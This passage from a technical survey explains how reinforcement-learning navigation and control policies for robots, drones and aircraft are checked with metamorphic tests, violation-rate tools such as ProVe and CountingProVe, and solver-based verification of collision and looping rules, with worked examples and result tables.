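The actions mirror each other, so the pair passes at this step. But the winning margin is 1.1 for "turn left" in the original scene and only 0.2 for "turn right" in the mirrored one, so a slightly different reading could produce a mismatch. The tester therefore also compares the whole runs. If the robot clears the box by 20 cm in the original scene and 34 cm in the mirrored one, the 14 cm difference exceeds a tolerance of 10 cm and counts as a violation, even though the robot passes safely on the expected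 side in both runs.

In some scenes, a policy can't both pass the mirror test and avoid the box. If the box and the goal are both exactly in the middle, the mirrored observation is identical to the original, so a deterministic policy must choose the same action for both. If it turns left in the original scene, the relation requires it to turn right in the mirrored one. The only action that satisfies the relation is driving forward, into the box. Testers should leave out scenes that are nearly their own mirror image. They should also drop the mirror test for a robot meant to keep left, because it breaks the relation by design.

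One-sided practice can also make a policy asymmetric. *Addressing imperfect symmetry* (2023) gives the example of a humanoid robot that meets more left turns than right turns early in its maze training. *PRISM* adds a penalty during training for responses that don't mirror each other.

Another relation is that the robot's behaviour should not change when an obstacle far behind it moves. The Turtlebot satisfies this by design as long as it faces away from the obstacle, because its lidar only covers the area ahead. The test is more useful for a robot with a wider field of view, such as the one used by Jestel and colleagues. An obstacle five metres behind that robot and to one side changes some of its lidar readings, and the network may react to them.

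### Metamorphic tests of robots and vehicles

The largest of these studies concerns robot arms. Valle, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots*, tested five networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. They changed each of 1,864 successful simulated runs in five ways, which gave 9,320 pairs of original and changed runs. Three of the changes should not have affected the arm's path: using a synonym in the instruction, slightly changing the brightness and adding an irrelevant object. The other two, negating the instruction and moving the target, should have changed the path.

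The number of violations depended heavily on the limit set for the distance between the paths. 77% of the pairs broke their relation at a limit of 0.1 m, 48% at 0.2 m and 25% at 0.3 m. These shares largely follow from how the researchers chose the limits, which were near the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles of the distances in preliminary results. A tester can instead set the limit by repeating the unchanged scene and measuring how far apart the paths are, then count a change in the scene as having an effect only if it moves the path further than that.

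The extra object caused the most violations in 14 of the 20 combinations of network and task at the loosest limit. These violations may not be faults, because the object was only 10 cm from the target and an arm might have good reason to approach differently when something is that close. Still, in a sample of the failures, the usual check of the final result mostly caught unfinished tasks, while the metamorphic tests also caught problems that it missed, such as needlessly long paths, jerky movements and collisions.

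Adigun, Eisele and Felderer (2022), in *Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations*, applied two metamorphic relations to simulated drones, one for a single drone and one for several, and found weaknesses in the drones' obstacle avoidance. *Evaluating Human Trajectory Prediction with Metamorphic Testing* (2024) uses mirrored scenes to test programs that predict where people will walk. For cars, *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) uses eleven relations. One requires a car avoiding an obstacle to keep its steering unchanged when other road users are added to the scene, and another requires the same when the obstacle changes size. Both are debatable; a wider obstacle, for example, may require the car to steer further around it. Testers who use a metamorphic relation don't have to specify the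 correct path, but they still have to justify the relation.

### Behaviour as a number

All of these tests need runs. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, propose measuring a behaviour directly on the policy. They define a behaviour as a pattern of actions that recurs over many episodes, can be stronger or weaker, and belongs to particular situations. A behaviour measure is any function that assigns a number to a policy, and a larger number means that the policy shows the behaviour more strongly. Many of their examples have the form

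m(π) = average of π(a | o) over all observations o in D

where D is a fixed set of observations and π(a | o) is the probability that the policy chooses action a on observation o. For the Turtlebot, D could hold 200 observations with an obstacle close ahead on the right, and a could be the left turn. The policy is deterministic, so each probability is 0 or 1. If it turns left on 170 of the observations, m is 0.85. A designer could calculate this number for all 780 policies from the study by Amir and colleagues without driving a metre.

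As a demonstration, Rachum and colleagues trained a simulated car on a four-lane motorway. It first learned to slow down and keep right, and later to drive faster, because the extra reward for speed outweighed the penalties for more crashes. To measure this behaviour, they picked six situations in which a lane change or an acceleration had led to a crash two steps later, and averaged the car's probability of taking that action. They tracked this average during training but left explaining its value to future work.

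The weak point is the choice of D. Some of the observations in it may never occur when the policy runs, and the policy's output for those can be arbitrary. Rachum and colleagues also give the example of a car that overtakes when the vehicle ahead is 10 m away. If D contains only situations with a gap of 20 m, the car appears not to overtake at all. Behaviour that unfolds in stages, such as entering a dead end and coming out again, needs a more complicated measure. Even when the value is high, the designers still need runs to find out how often the robot gets into the situation.

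### Who chooses the scenes

Designers tend to test the situations they thought of, and they probably trained the policy for the same ones. The policy has less of an advantage if an independent tester picks the scenes after training has ended. A published set of test scenes becomes less useful over time because developers can train on it, a risk that Blüml and colleagues acknowledge for their own set of games. Testers can reduce this risk by publishing the kinds of scene and keeping the exact layouts secret until after the test. They should also store the layout, settings and log of every run so that others can repeat it, as *Replicable Simulation-Based Robot Validation through Provenance* (2026) illustrates with a simulated Turtlebot 4.

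A program can also choose the scenes. In search-based testing, it varies a scene, keeps the versions that come closest to causing a failure, and varies those again. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) starts with the hardest scenes, because most random tests of an agent that rarely fails find no failure.

Shrinah, Bennett and Eder (2026), in *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs*, searched for layouts of two boxes that bring a simulated drone within 1.5 m of an obstacle. Ten numbers describe each layout. The researchers simulated a flight through each of 2,716 random layouts and used the results to train a small network to predict the drone's smallest clearance. The network quickly screened many new layouts, and they ran only the most promising and varied ones in the full simulator. On average, 42% of these brought the drone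 too close, compared with about 10% of the random layouts.

The drone was the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the selection of scenes. Even the 10% isn't the rate for ordinary flights, because the random generator deliberately spread its layouts evenly over categories such as passage width. Likewise, a search might find 50 departures in 60 tests of a Turtlebot that departs in only 2% of the rooms where it will work. The 50 scenes are useful for repairs, but to estimate the rate the designers need a separate random sample of those rooms. (They would also need a large one, because a few dozen runs without a departure can't establish that departures are rare.)

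Failure counts can also mislead because a search that starts from known failures may find the same ones again, and the final policy may no longer fail in a scene where an early version did. *DreamTest* (2026) therefore reruns each scene with the final policy and counts only new failures.

A search for unpredictable behaviour also needs a score for how far the robot departs from what is expected, such as its distance from the expected path or from the mirrored one. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a search that changes the agents' starting positions to push their total reward below a threshold. For the Turtlebot, such a search would find collisions but miss most strange behaviour, because it hardly lowers the reward.

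### From the simulator to the robot

Most of these results come from simulators, where a tester can run thousands of scenes and mirror them exactly. On a real floor, one wheel may grip better than the other, so a robot can fail a mirror test even if its policy is symmetric. Shrinah and colleagues also point out that a drone may respond differently to the same layout of obstacles if its speed or heading is different when it arrives. Their network's predictions did not always carry over from one flight route to another, even within the simulator.

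Testers can make simulated scenes harsher by disturbing the sensors. In *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation in Denied Sensor Environments* (2024), Wisniewski, Chatzithanos and colleagues used a simulated maze with rectangular zones that added errors of up to several metres to the lidar readings or turned the camera image black. They also had to change how the simulator detected collisions, because it had relied on the lidar and the added noise could have made it register crashes that never happened.

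The maze tests by Jestel and colleagues are encouraging because the policy without memory had trouble both in simulation and on the real robot, though the real test was a single run. Valle and colleagues worked only in simulation, and Guerrier and colleagues report results only from real robots, so neither study shows how well simulated and real results agree. A designer can check this for a particular robot by running each of the five scenes a hundred times in the simulator and perhaps ten times in the real world. If the robot passes the box on the left in 98 of the simulated runs but only six of the real ones, the simulated results for that scene are not a reliable guide to how the robot will behave in the building.

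## Measuring how much of the sensor space breaks a rule

Tests in chosen scenes cover only the observations that come up in those scenes. A designer can also examine a whole set of observations at once without test runs, for example every observation with an obstacle close on the right. A program can calculate the share of this set on which the policy turns right anyway. This measures how well the policy matches expectations across sensor readings instead of runs. It resembles the behaviour measure of Rachum and colleagues, but uses a continuous range of observations instead of a fixed list.

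### Writing a behavioural rule

In 2021, Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli, in *Formal Verification of Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Tasks in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed rules of the form

if x₀ ∈ [a₀, b₀] and … and xₙ ∈ [aₙ, bₙ], then yⱼ > yᵢ

Each x is one of the policy's inputs and each y is the score of one action. The condition gives every input a permitted range, so the permitted observations fill a box with one dimension per input. The conclusion restricts the order of the scores. Since the robot takes the action with the highest score, "always go straight" means that going straight outscores every other action, and "never turn left" means that at least one other action outscores turning left.

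Their navigation policy drove a Turtlebot at constant speed. It received 11 lidar readings and the direction of the goal, and it chose between turning left, turning right and going straight. It had to follow three rules:

- If the goal is in front of the robot and the lidar detects no obstacle, go straight.
- If there is an obstacle close on the left, never turn left.
- If there is an obstacle close on the right, never turn right.

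Corsi and colleagues argue that a few rules like these can describe sensible behaviour without deep knowledge of the environment. But a short list can still allow seriously flawed behaviour. For example, a policy that always goes straight satisfies all three rules, even though it will collide with any wall in front of it.

Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties*, added a rule against driving forward when an obstacle is close in front. If the middle lidar reading is between 0 and 0.05 of the sensor's range, the policy must not choose "forward", whatever the other ten readings and wherever the goal is. They chose 0.05 because the robot needs that much room to turn away at top speed. Rules can also conflict when obstacles are close in front and on both sides, because they forbid forward, left and right, and a policy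 with only those three actions has to break one of them.

### How ProVe bounds the scores

The box contains far too many observations to try one by one. ProVe, the tool that Corsi and colleagues built for these rules, calculates limits for each score instead. It passes ranges through the network where a normal run passes single numbers. If a unit's inputs lie between lᵢ and uᵢ, its weights are wᵢ and its constant is b, then its weighted sum lies between these limits:

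lower limit = b + Σ (max(wᵢ, 0) × lᵢ + min(wᵢ, 0) × uᵢ)

upper limit = b + Σ (max(wᵢ, 0) × uᵢ + min(wᵢ, 0) × lᵢ)

A positive weight turns a low input into a low result, and a negative weight turns it into a high one. If the network's units replace negative results with zero, ProVe also replaces negative limits with zero. After the last layer, ProVe has a range for every action's score. If the highest possible score for "right" is below the lowest possible score for "left", the robot never turns right for any input in the box. If the lowest possible score for "right" is above the highest possible score of every other action, it always turns right.

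When the ranges overlap, ProVe's result is still inconclusive. The calculated ranges are often too wide, because the method ignores how the units depend on each other. Suppose two units both pass on an input x between 0 and 1, and the output is twice the first minus the second. The output equals x, but the calculation pairs the lowest value of one unit with the highest value of the other and gives a range from −1 to 2. The excess can be much larger in real networks. In *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification*, Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli (2020) compared the output range calculated by Neurify, an established tool, with the outputs for ten million sampled inputs on a network for aircraft. The sampled outputs spanned about 0.009, while Neurify's range was 11 wide.

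Even exact score ranges can overlap when one action always scores higher. If "left" scores x and "right" scores x − 0.1, with x between 0 and 1, the ranges are 0 to 1 and −0.1 to 0.9, although "left" scores higher for every x.

ProVe deals with both problems by splitting the box and repeating the calculation on each part. In the example with two units, splitting x at 0.5 shrinks the range to between −0.5 and 1.5, and ten equal slices shrink it to between −0.1 and 1.1. In the example with "left" and "right", the two ranges don't overlap in any slice narrower than 0.1. ProVe sets aside the parts in which every observation satisfies the rule or every observation breaks it, and splits the rest again. The violation rate is the volume of the parts that break the rule, divided by the volume of the whole box.

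### A worked example

Suppose an invented policy has two inputs, both in metres: x₀, the distance to the nearest obstacle on the right, and x₁, the distance to the nearest one on the left. The score for "right" is x₀ + 0.5 × x₁, and the score for "left" is always 0.4. The rule forbids "right" when x₀ is between 0 and 0.2 and x₁ is between 0 and 1.

Over the whole box, the score for "right" ranges from 0 to 0.7. This range includes 0.4, so the first calculation settles nothing. Cutting the box at x₁ = 0.4 and x₁ = 0.8 gives three slices:

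| Left distance x₁ | Score for "right" | Score for "left" | Result | Share of the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.4 | 0 to 0.4 | 0.4 | Rule satisfied | 40% |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.4 | Undecided | 40% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0.4 to 0.7 | 0.4 | Rule broken | 20% |

The scores tie at one corner of the first slice and one corner of the last, but a single point has no area. The violation rate must therefore be between 20% and 60%. Splitting the undecided slice in half along both inputs makes four smaller boxes. One satisfies the rule, one breaks it and two remain undecided, which narrows the rate to between 30% and 50%. Another round narrows it to between 35% and 45%.

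This policy is simple enough to check by hand. It turns right when x₁ is greater than 0.8 − 2 × x₀. That threshold falls linearly from 0.8 to 0.4 as x₀ rises from 0 to 0.2, so it averages 0.6, and the exact violation rate is 40%.

Splitting takes more computation as the number of inputs grows. The Turtlebot policy with 11 lidar readings and the direction of the goal has 12 inputs. Halving each of them once makes 4,096 boxes, and halving them again makes nearly 17 million. ProVe therefore checks many boxes in parallel on a graphics processor and stops splitting them at a minimum size, which Corsi and colleagues set to the precision of the lidar for their navigation policy. ProVe took 19 minutes in total to check 15 standard rules for aircraft networks, while Neurify took about seven hours, though Neurify was faster on four of them.

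### Violation rates of trained policies

The clearest evidence that the violation rate is useful comes from aircraft collision avoidance. The ACAS Xu system advises a pilot to turn weakly or strongly left or right, or to do nothing. Corsi and colleagues (2021) trained many networks for this task and selected six that earned the maximum reward but had very different violation rates. They used only two rules, which forbid turning left when another aircraft is close on the left and turning right when one is close on the right.

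| Violation rate | Estimated collision rate |
|---|---|
| about 50% | 14.21% |
| about 40% | 9.34% |
| about 30% | 8.22% |
| about 20% | 5.04% |
| about 10% | 3.71% |
| about 5% | 0.72% |

A network that satisfied all 15 standard rules had a collision rate of 0.56%, hardly better than the network with a violation rate of 5% on the two simple rules. All six networks had the same reward, so comparing rewards would not have shown any of these differences. But Corsi and colleagues calculated the collision rates by comparing each network's choices with the correct actions in a dataset of dangerous situations, not by simulating flights. The collision rate also ranges from about a seventh to somewhat more than a third of the violation rate, so one can't be converted into the other.

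For mapless navigation, they tracked both the success rate and the violation rate during training. Policies with the same success rate had clearly different violation rates. Late in training, the violation rate rose again as the robot learned shorter, more dangerous paths, though it still reached its goals. In the 2020 experiments, Corsi and colleagues noticed the same change when the policies began to drive the robot closer to obstacles. A designer who picks the last version of a policy because its success rate is still high may therefore pick a worse one.

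The violation rate alone isn't enough to choose a policy either. It was low early in training, when the policies couldn't yet navigate and mostly stayed near their starting point.

ProVe also returns the boxes that break the rule, which a robot can use as a shield. Before each action, a program checks whether the current observation lies in one of these boxes. For a robot arm with low violation rates, the check took less time than one arm movement, which lasts 0.01 seconds. Corsi and colleagues calculated that at a violation rate of about 12%, the check would take about one second, too slow for the arm to move without pauses.

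### Does the violation rate limit the chance of failure?

In 2021, Corsi and colleagues called the violation rate an upper bound on the actual probability of failure. Their evidence was that, over 10,000 runs of a simulated cart balancing a pole, the controller rarely met the observations on which it broke the rule. But a year earlier, the same authors had written that violation rates do not measure the true probability, because some observations are more common than others, and that a rate may be an upper or a lower bound.

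The earlier statement is correct. Let V be the part of the box that breaks the rule, and let p(x) be the probability density with which the robot meets observation x when it is somewhere in the box. Then

share of these observations on which the robot breaks the rule = ∫ p(x) dx over V

This equals the violation rate if the robot meets all observations in the box equally often. In the worked example, the policy's violation rate is 40% wherever the robot drives. If the robot drives along a wall on its right, with its left side always open, it only meets observations with x₁ above 0.8 and turns towards the wall every time. In a narrow corridor, where x₁ stays below 0.4, it never breaks the rule.

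A designer who knows something about the building can calculate a valid upper bound on the real share. If no observation is more than k times as common as it would be under an even spread, the real share is at most k times the violation rate. For the robot with the open left side, the violation rate is 40% and k is at least 5, so the bound is at least 200%, which is useless because a share can't exceed 100%.

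Real lidar readings are far from evenly spread over the box. In an open room, most beams return their maximum reading, and beams that hit the same wall give related readings. A random point in the box has an independent value for every beam, as if the room were full of thin posts. The rule against driving forward leaves ten lidar readings free, and all ten exceed 90% of their range in only one ten-billionth of the box. A policy could therefore break the rule in every open room and still have a violation rate close to zero.

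The chance of failure also depends on how long the robot drives. Suppose the robot breaks a rule on 2% of the observations in its box, and it meets 50 observations from that box in one run. If these were independent, it would break the rule at least once in 64% of runs. In practice, successive observations are closely related, so the real figure could be much lower. Breaking a rule also doesn't always cause a collision, and the policy that always goes straight crashes without breaking any of the three original rules.

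None of this affects a rule that holds for every observation in the box, because the robot can't break it on any of them, however often each one occurs.

### Counting the violating inputs

In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) studied how hard it is to calculate an exact violation rate. They treated the inputs as a very fine grid and set out to count the points that break the rule. Their exact method uses an existing verification program to check whether a box of inputs contains any observation that breaks the rule and any that satisfies it. If the box contains both, the method halves it and repeats the checks on each half. Otherwise, the points in the box all break the rule or all satisfy it, so the method counts them together.

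Finding out whether any violating input exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large case. Marzari and colleagues proved that counting the violating inputs is #P-complete, or as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula, which experts expect to be harder still. In practice, an exact count took between 196 and 234 minutes for networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 units. With five inputs, the count had not finished after 24 hours, and the Turtlebot policy in the 2021 paper has 12 inputs.

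Their faster method, CountingProVe, examines only a small part of the box. It samples violating points, cuts the box so that about half of them fall on each side, and keeps one side at random. After s cuts, the remaining box is small enough for an exact count, and multiplying its violating volume by 2ˢ gives an estimate for the whole box. In the worked example, half of the violating area lies above x₁ = 0.8. If the method cuts there and keeps the upper part, it finds violations that fill 20% of the original box and doubles this to get the correct 40%.

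Because the procedure uses only a sample of the violating points, its cuts are uneven and a single estimate can be far off. Marzari and colleagues therefore multiply each estimate by 2^(−β), where β is a small safety factor, repeat the procedure t times and keep the lowest result. On average, a reduced estimate is 2^(−β) times the true rate. Markov's inequality limits how often a positive quantity can exceed its average by a given factor, so the probability that a reduced estimate exceeds the true rate is less than 2^(−β). The probability that all t estimates exceed it is less than 2^(−βt). With β = 0.02 and t = 350, this is 0.8%, so the lowest estimate is a valid lower limit with more than 99% confidence. Running the same procedure on the inputs that satisfy the rule gives an upper limit.

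For a network with an exact violation rate of 20.78%, the method gave a range of 19.7% to 22.6% in 42 minutes. It took five hours on a network with ten inputs. The method is useful for comparing finished policies but far too slow to repeat throughout training.

A violation rate doesn't show where the violations are, so a designer can't use it to repair them. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) addressed this in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*. Their method, ε-ProVe, splits the box much as ProVe does, but tests 3,500 random observations in each part instead of calculating limits. If none of them breaks the rule, the method lists that part as safe. With this many observations, violations make up at most 0.5% of each listed part, with 99.9% confidence.

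On a mapless navigation policy with 22 inputs and five actions, ε-ProVe took about a minute to find 545 safe regions that filled 64.72% of the box. Testing a million random observations from the whole box took 0.6 seconds and put the safe share at 67.59%. Plain sampling is thus the better choice for a designer who only wants that share. Neither method can prove that a rule holds, because a small violating region may lie between the samples.

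The reporting of these results is also confusing because both papers use "SAT" to mean that some input breaks a rule, while the 2021 paper that introduced ProVe uses it to mean that the rule holds.

### Starting the robot near a violation

A low violation rate may matter little if the robot rarely meets the inputs that cause the violations. In *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when the robot does meet them. They call the violation rate the "adversarial rate" and also calculate it for separate regions of the input space to map where a policy breaks its rules.

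Their navigation policies used 15 lidar readings and the goal's position to control the speed and turning of a Turtlebot 4. The researchers first measured collisions from ordinary starting positions, then from situations close to the violating inputs that ProVe had found. Each row of the table is one policy, and PPO and TD3 are two widely used learning algorithms.

| Algorithm | Adversarial rate | Collisions from ordinary starts | Collisions from starts near violations |
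|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.8% | 1% | 19% |
| PPO | 1.4% | 2% | 23% |
| PPO | 1.9% | 1% | 17% |
| PPO | 2.1% | 1% | 20% |
| PPO | 2.8% | 2% | 21% |
| TD3 | 1.0% | 1% | 12% |
| TD3 | 2.1% | 1% | 19% |
| TD3 | 4.5% | 1% | 26% |
| TD3 | 6.5% | 2% | 34% |

All nine policies collided far more often from the starts near violations. To check whether these starts were simply difficult, for instance because the robot stood close to a wall, the researchers took the starts found for one PPO policy and ran the other four from them. Those four collided in only 1 to 3% of runs, so the danger came from the particular policy for which the starts were found.

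The adversarial rate itself is a weaker guide. Among the TD3 policies, a higher rate went with more collisions near violations, but among the PPO policies it didn't. In two PPO policies, the ordinary collision rate was slightly higher than the adversarial rate, which couldn't happen if the adversarial rate were an upper bound. The differences are within the variation between tests, and the two rates count different things, but these results don't support the 2021 claim.

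In a simpler grid world, the researchers tested each policy over about 120,000 moves and saw no collisions, but ProVe still found adversarial rates between 0.05% and 0.09%. The maps differed widely between policies trained with the same settings but different random seeds. They also changed during a single training run, so a repair at one stage can leave or create violations elsewhere. A designer therefore has to repeat the check on the final version of each policy.

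Larger networks tended to have higher rates of rule-breaking. For navigation, the average rose from 1.69% with two layers of 32 units to 4.59% with six layers of 256. Each average covers only four policies, and the results for the smaller sizes overlap. All of these networks passed the same success threshold, which suggests that the extra size increased rule-breaking and wasn't needed for the task.

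### Rules as a penalty during training

Designers can also use the violation rate while a policy is still learning. With an ordinary collision penalty, the robot learns only after it has hit an obstacle. Marchesini and colleagues subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the robot enters a situation that one of their rules covers. The program draws random observations from the rule's box, feeds them to the network and counts how often it outputs the forbidden action. The penalty grows with that share. If the robot collides, the program adds a new rule against taking the same action on similar observations.

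The calculation has to be quick because training repeats it many times. On ten partly trained policies, ProVe gave an average violation rate of 76.53% and took about 2 minutes 37 seconds. An estimate from 100 samples gave 76.00% in about 0.05 seconds.

After training, the researchers used ProVe to compare policies trained with the rule penalty to policies trained with a plain collision penalty. The rule penalty lowered the sum of the three rules' violation rates by about 8% with fixed obstacles and about 30% with moving ones. In a new simulated room, the rule-penalty policies reached 7.7 goals on average, against 6.4 for the collision-penalty policies, and had a collision cost of 17.9, against 25.5. Policies with no penalty reached 10.0 goals at a collision cost of 52.0, so the rule penalty still reduced success.

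### Sensor error in the situations a robot meets

*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) avoids unrealistic observations by starting from recorded runs. Its method, VIA, trains a policy to limit the penalty in its worst runs, then checks the policy at each situation along its paths. The check allows every input to be wrong by up to 0.01 and calculates bounds on the robot's forward and turning speeds.

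Like ProVe, this calculation gives limits that the network's outputs can't go outside. It approximates the outputs with polynomials and adds a range for the remaining error, which gives tighter limits than using ranges alone. For VIA's policy, the limits were on average 0.019 m/s apart for forward speed and 0.087 radians per second (about 5 degrees per second) apart for turning. This width also matters for repeatability because it limits how much a small sensor error can change the robot's next action.

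A program then takes the lowest, middle and highest value of each speed and simulates the robot's next movement for all nine combinations. A situation passes if the robot stays more than 0.4 m from every obstacle in all nine. The safety rate is the share of situations that pass. Common situations therefore count more than rare ones, as they should, but situations that never came up in the recorded runs don't count. He and colleagues point out that the limits on the speeds are proven but the safety result is not, because the nine combinations are only a sample of the possible movements.

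In the results below, TD3 has no safety constraint, while RCPO penalises the average number of steps the robot spends less than half a metre from an obstacle.

| Method | Success | Collisions | Average cost | Safety rate, all runs | Safety rate, runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 76.7% | 15.0% | not reported | 98.4% | 85.2% |
| RCPO | 90.0% | 4.0% | 1.17 | 97.4% | 91.7% |
| VIA | 98.3% | 1.7% | 1.52 | 99.1% | 94.4% |

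He et al. emphasise that RCPO has the lowest average cost but VIA has the highest safety rate, so average cost doesn't capture every risk. The safety rate doesn't either. TD3 had nearly four times as many collisions as RCPO but a higher safety rate over all runs, probably because most situations in any run are far from obstacles and easy to pass. When VIA's policy drove a real Jackal robot in 500 trials, collisions rose from 1.7% to 8.0%, while the safety rate went from 99.1% to 99.2%.

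The check also covers only the robot's next movement. A robot can pass the check at the entrance to a gap that is too narrow, and pass it again one step further in, when it no longer has room to turn round.

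## Checking for collisions and endless turning by formal verification

ProVe calculates how much of a rule's box consists of observations on which the policy breaks the rule. A designer who wants a guarantee only needs to know whether the box contains any such observation. A solver can determine this, often in seconds for a network as small as the Turtlebot's. It can also check several moves in a row, which matters because left turns are harmful only when the robot makes many of them in a row, such as a hundred.

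### How a solver finds a violation

The designer gives the solver the network, a permitted range for each input and the output that the rule forbids. The solver treats these as equations and inequalities and looks for an input that satisfies them all. If it finds one, the network violates the rule, which anyone can confirm by running the network on that input. If it shows that no such input exists, the rule holds for every observation within the permitted ranges, including untested ones.

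The hidden units make the search hard because each one replaces a negative sum with zero. Once the solver assumes, for each unit, either that its sum is negative or that it isn't, the network becomes a linear formula, and standard methods can determine whether the inequalities have a solution.

Suppose a toy policy has one input x, the distance to an obstacle straight ahead, which may lie between 0.135 and 0.185 m. Its only hidden unit calculates x − 0.15 and replaces a negative result with zero. The score for "forward" is ten times the unit's output, the score for "left" is always 0.2, and the rule forbids "forward". The solver goes through both cases:

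- If x is at most 0.15, the unit outputs zero, so "forward" scores 0 and "left" wins.
- If x is above 0.15, "forward" scores 10x − 1.5, which is more than 0.2 when x is above 0.17.

The permitted range goes up to 0.185, so x = 0.18 is a violation. If "left" always scored 0.4 instead, x would have to be above 0.19, which is outside the range. Neither case would then have a solution, so the rule would hold.

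The Turtlebot network has 32 hidden units, which gives up to 4.3 billion combinations of cases. Marabou, the solver that Amir and colleagues used, avoids checking most of them by calculating ranges for the units, much as ProVe does. If a unit's sum can't be positive anywhere in the permitted set, the solver can skip one of that unit's two cases.

### Three rules against collisions

Three learning algorithms produced the 780 policies, 260 each. DDQN learns to estimate how much reward each action will lead to. Reinforce directly adjusts the probability of each action. PPO combines the two approaches and limits how much the policy can change in one update.

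Under the first collision rule, the robot must not drive forward when the middle beam measures an obstacle between 13.5 and 18.5 cm away and the other six beams measure at least 20 cm. The lidar sits in the middle of the robot, so nothing can be closer than 13.5 cm, and a 5 cm step from 18.5 cm leaves no room. The 20 cm on the other beams leaves enough space to turn, so the robot always has a safe alternative. The rule applies whatever the direction of the goal, as long as the robot has not yet reached it. The other two rules are the same except that the obstacle is on the beam 30 degrees to the left or right of the middle, where the robot's body would still hit it. A robot that breaks any of these rules collides within two steps.

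### Encoding several moves without a map

In endless turning, each decision depends on the readings that the previous turn produced. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, 2023) describes the general method for checking k moves in a row. The solver works on k copies of the network at once, and extra equations make each copy's inputs match what the robot would sense after the action chosen by the previous copy.

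These equations are hard to write for a robot without a map. After the robot drives 5 cm forward, its new readings depend on the shapes of obstacles that it has only partly measured. If the equations didn't constrain the new readings, a wall might vanish between two steps, and the solver would report loops that can't happen in any room.

Amir and colleagues got round this by considering only turns on the spot and by spacing the beams 30 degrees apart, which is also the robot's turning angle. After a right turn, each beam points where its right-hand neighbour pointed before. Only the beam on the far right gives a new reading, as in this invented example with distances in metres:

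| Beam, from left to right | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the right turn | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| After the right turn | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.90 | new |

The distance to the goal stays the same and the goal's direction shifts by 30 degrees. The solver can assign any permitted value to the new reading.

To find a left-right alternation, the solver searches for an observation that makes the policy turn right, after which the shifted observation makes it turn left. The left turn restores all nine original inputs, so two decisions are enough to prove that the robot will alternate forever if nothing around it moves.

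A robot that keeps turning right returns to its first observation only after 360 / 30 = 12 turns. Eleven right turns would not prove a loop, because the robot might drive forward at the twelfth heading. This check therefore needs twelve copies of the network, with 384 hidden units and 108 inputs in total. But the beams can point in only twelve different directions, so twelve distances plus the direction and distance of the goal determine all 108 inputs. One rule covers full circles to the right, and another covers full circles to the left. All three loop rules require every reading to be at least 20 cm, so the robot is never boxed in.

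The designers want the robot to eventually reach its goal, but they couldn't write that as a rule without a map, so they used these rules instead. The solver can't detect a robot that keeps driving round a table or back into the same dead end, because those loops include forward moves.

The matching angles make the check easier but don't cause the loops, which also occur with other angles. In one simulated example, a policy made the robot alternate endlessly between right and left turns. With an extra obstacle 30 degrees to the robot's left, the same policy got it out of the loop and to the goal, though few people would expect another obstacle to help.

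### Results for the 780 policies

Checking 780 policies against six rules required 4,680 checks, each with a 12-hour time limit. The table shows how many policies broke each rule, out of those for which the solver reached an answer.

| Rule against | DDQN | Reinforce | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision straight ahead | 248 of 260 | 254 of 260 | 197 of 260 |
| Collision ahead on the left | 259 of 260 | 255 of 260 | 196 of 260 |
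| Collision ahead on the right | 258 of 260 | 252 of 260 | 207 of 260 |
| Left-right alternation | 260 of 260 | 145 of 260 | 214 of 259 |
| Full circles to the left | 56 of 133 | 5 of 190 | 26 of 224 |
| Full circles to the right | 56 of 117 | 120 of 217 | 30 of 228 |

Of the 780 policies, 752 broke at least one collision rule: all 260 from DDQN, 256 from Reinforce and 236 from PPO. Another 26 broke only loop rules. The remaining two, both from PPO, broke neither kind of rule.

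PPO policies usually broke the fewest rules, but they were more prone to alternating between left and right than Reinforce policies. When Reinforce policies turned in full circles, they turned right in 96% of cases, while policies trained with the other two algorithms had no clear bias in direction. Amir and colleagues caution that PPO policies aren't necessarily better at the task, only less likely to fail in unusual situations.

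The solver usually took seconds to check a collision rule, minutes for an alternation and a few hours for a full circle. It timed out in 9.6% of all checks. All of these were full-circle checks, nearly 30% of which timed out. For DDQN, more than half of the full-circle checks ended without an answer, so those figures are the least certain in the table.

The solver counted a violation only if the forbidden action's output exceeded the others by a set margin, which makes a small sensor error less likely to undo the violations found. Because the three algorithms produce outputs on different scales, Amir and colleagues recorded about 4,000 ordinary decisions for each and chose a margin larger than the winning action's lead in three quarters of them. The margin was 0.042 for DDQN, 1.904 for Reinforce and 4.821 for PPO, and for the loop rules it was divided by the number of steps. But a robot drives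 forward whenever the output for that action is the highest, even by a tiny amount, so the two surviving policies, which have no violations above the margin, could still have some below it.

A solver can also check rules about sensible behaviour that have little to do with safety. Corsi looked for three behaviours the designers would not have expected in 60 other policies, all of which had learned from the reward alone and had a success rate of at least 85%. All 60 could turn back and forth on the spot and could turn away from a goal straight ahead even though the way was clear. At least 51 could turn more than 180 degrees in one direction; the solver ran out of time on the other nine.

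### How close a policy will drive to an obstacle

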